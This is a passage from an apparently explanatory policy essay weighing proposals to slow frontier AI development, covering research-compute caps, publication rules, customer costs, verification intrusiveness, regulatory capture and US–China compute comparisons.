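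It would also be the hardest of these rules to enforce through chips, because about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have needed no more than eight H100s. So inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and access to research organizations. A broad ban could also restrict ordinary computer science, because a faster way to train a medical model may work just as well for a much more general one.

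The AI 2040 scenario takes nearly the opposite approach and requires developers to publish their research. Publication lets governments and rivals see how fast algorithms are improving, and makes a company less willing to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy. It could also speed up progress, since developers can build on each other's results, and countries outside the agreement could use the same methods. Publication therefore works best alongside strict limits on compute. A ban on publishing would slow the spread of new methods, but the company that discovered them could still use them.

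### Cost and intrusion

A limit on research compute would probably free up more compute for customers at first. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so it could likely sell much of the compute it no longer used for research. Customers would be worse off later because better models would arrive more slowly.

Gan compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. The baseline assumes an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures from an AI Futures Project example. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking it entirely from customers would lower that chance to 58 percent, and customers would lose 11.5 percent of the period's services. Doing more of the safety work early would lower the chance to 51 percent with the same loss of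 services.

In that baseline, taking compute from customers is better than taking it from research if customers can use all the compute that research eventually frees, because slowing research also delays that extra compute. Research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64 percent of compute, and Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that it may. These risk figures are assumptions, so the comparison is more useful than the probabilities.

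Verification would also expose a lot of private information. Auditors would need close access to a company's unreleased models, experiments and methods, which are its most valuable secrets. Larsen and Dean's logs would include customer conversations that the company is allowed to keep. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, so some companies will accept at least part of this. Aguirre's remote governor would require more trust, since whoever controlled it could stop a data center.

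### Regulatory capture and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while Anthropic is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A rule's design could favor the leaders. If every company may use 15 percent of its compute for research, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival keeps ten times as much research compute. A waiting period does less to protect the leader, because the company with the strongest new model has the most to lose from not using it.

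Amodei hasn't asked for some of the protections a company might seek from new regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter safety rules in most areas and that obeying an AI law shouldn't shield companies from liability. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though it doesn't settle who should set the limits.

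Parrack argues that the United States, with nine times as much compute as China, can cap research compute and keep deploying AI. If American companies used 15 percent of their compute for research and Chinese companies used 65 percent, the United States would still have about twice as much research compute in total. But its chips are spread over more companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, so under these assumptions it would have about a fifth less for research. It could fall behind unless American companies shared their results or the government set a higher ceiling.

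Lifland doubts that any domestic rule can provide enough time. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.
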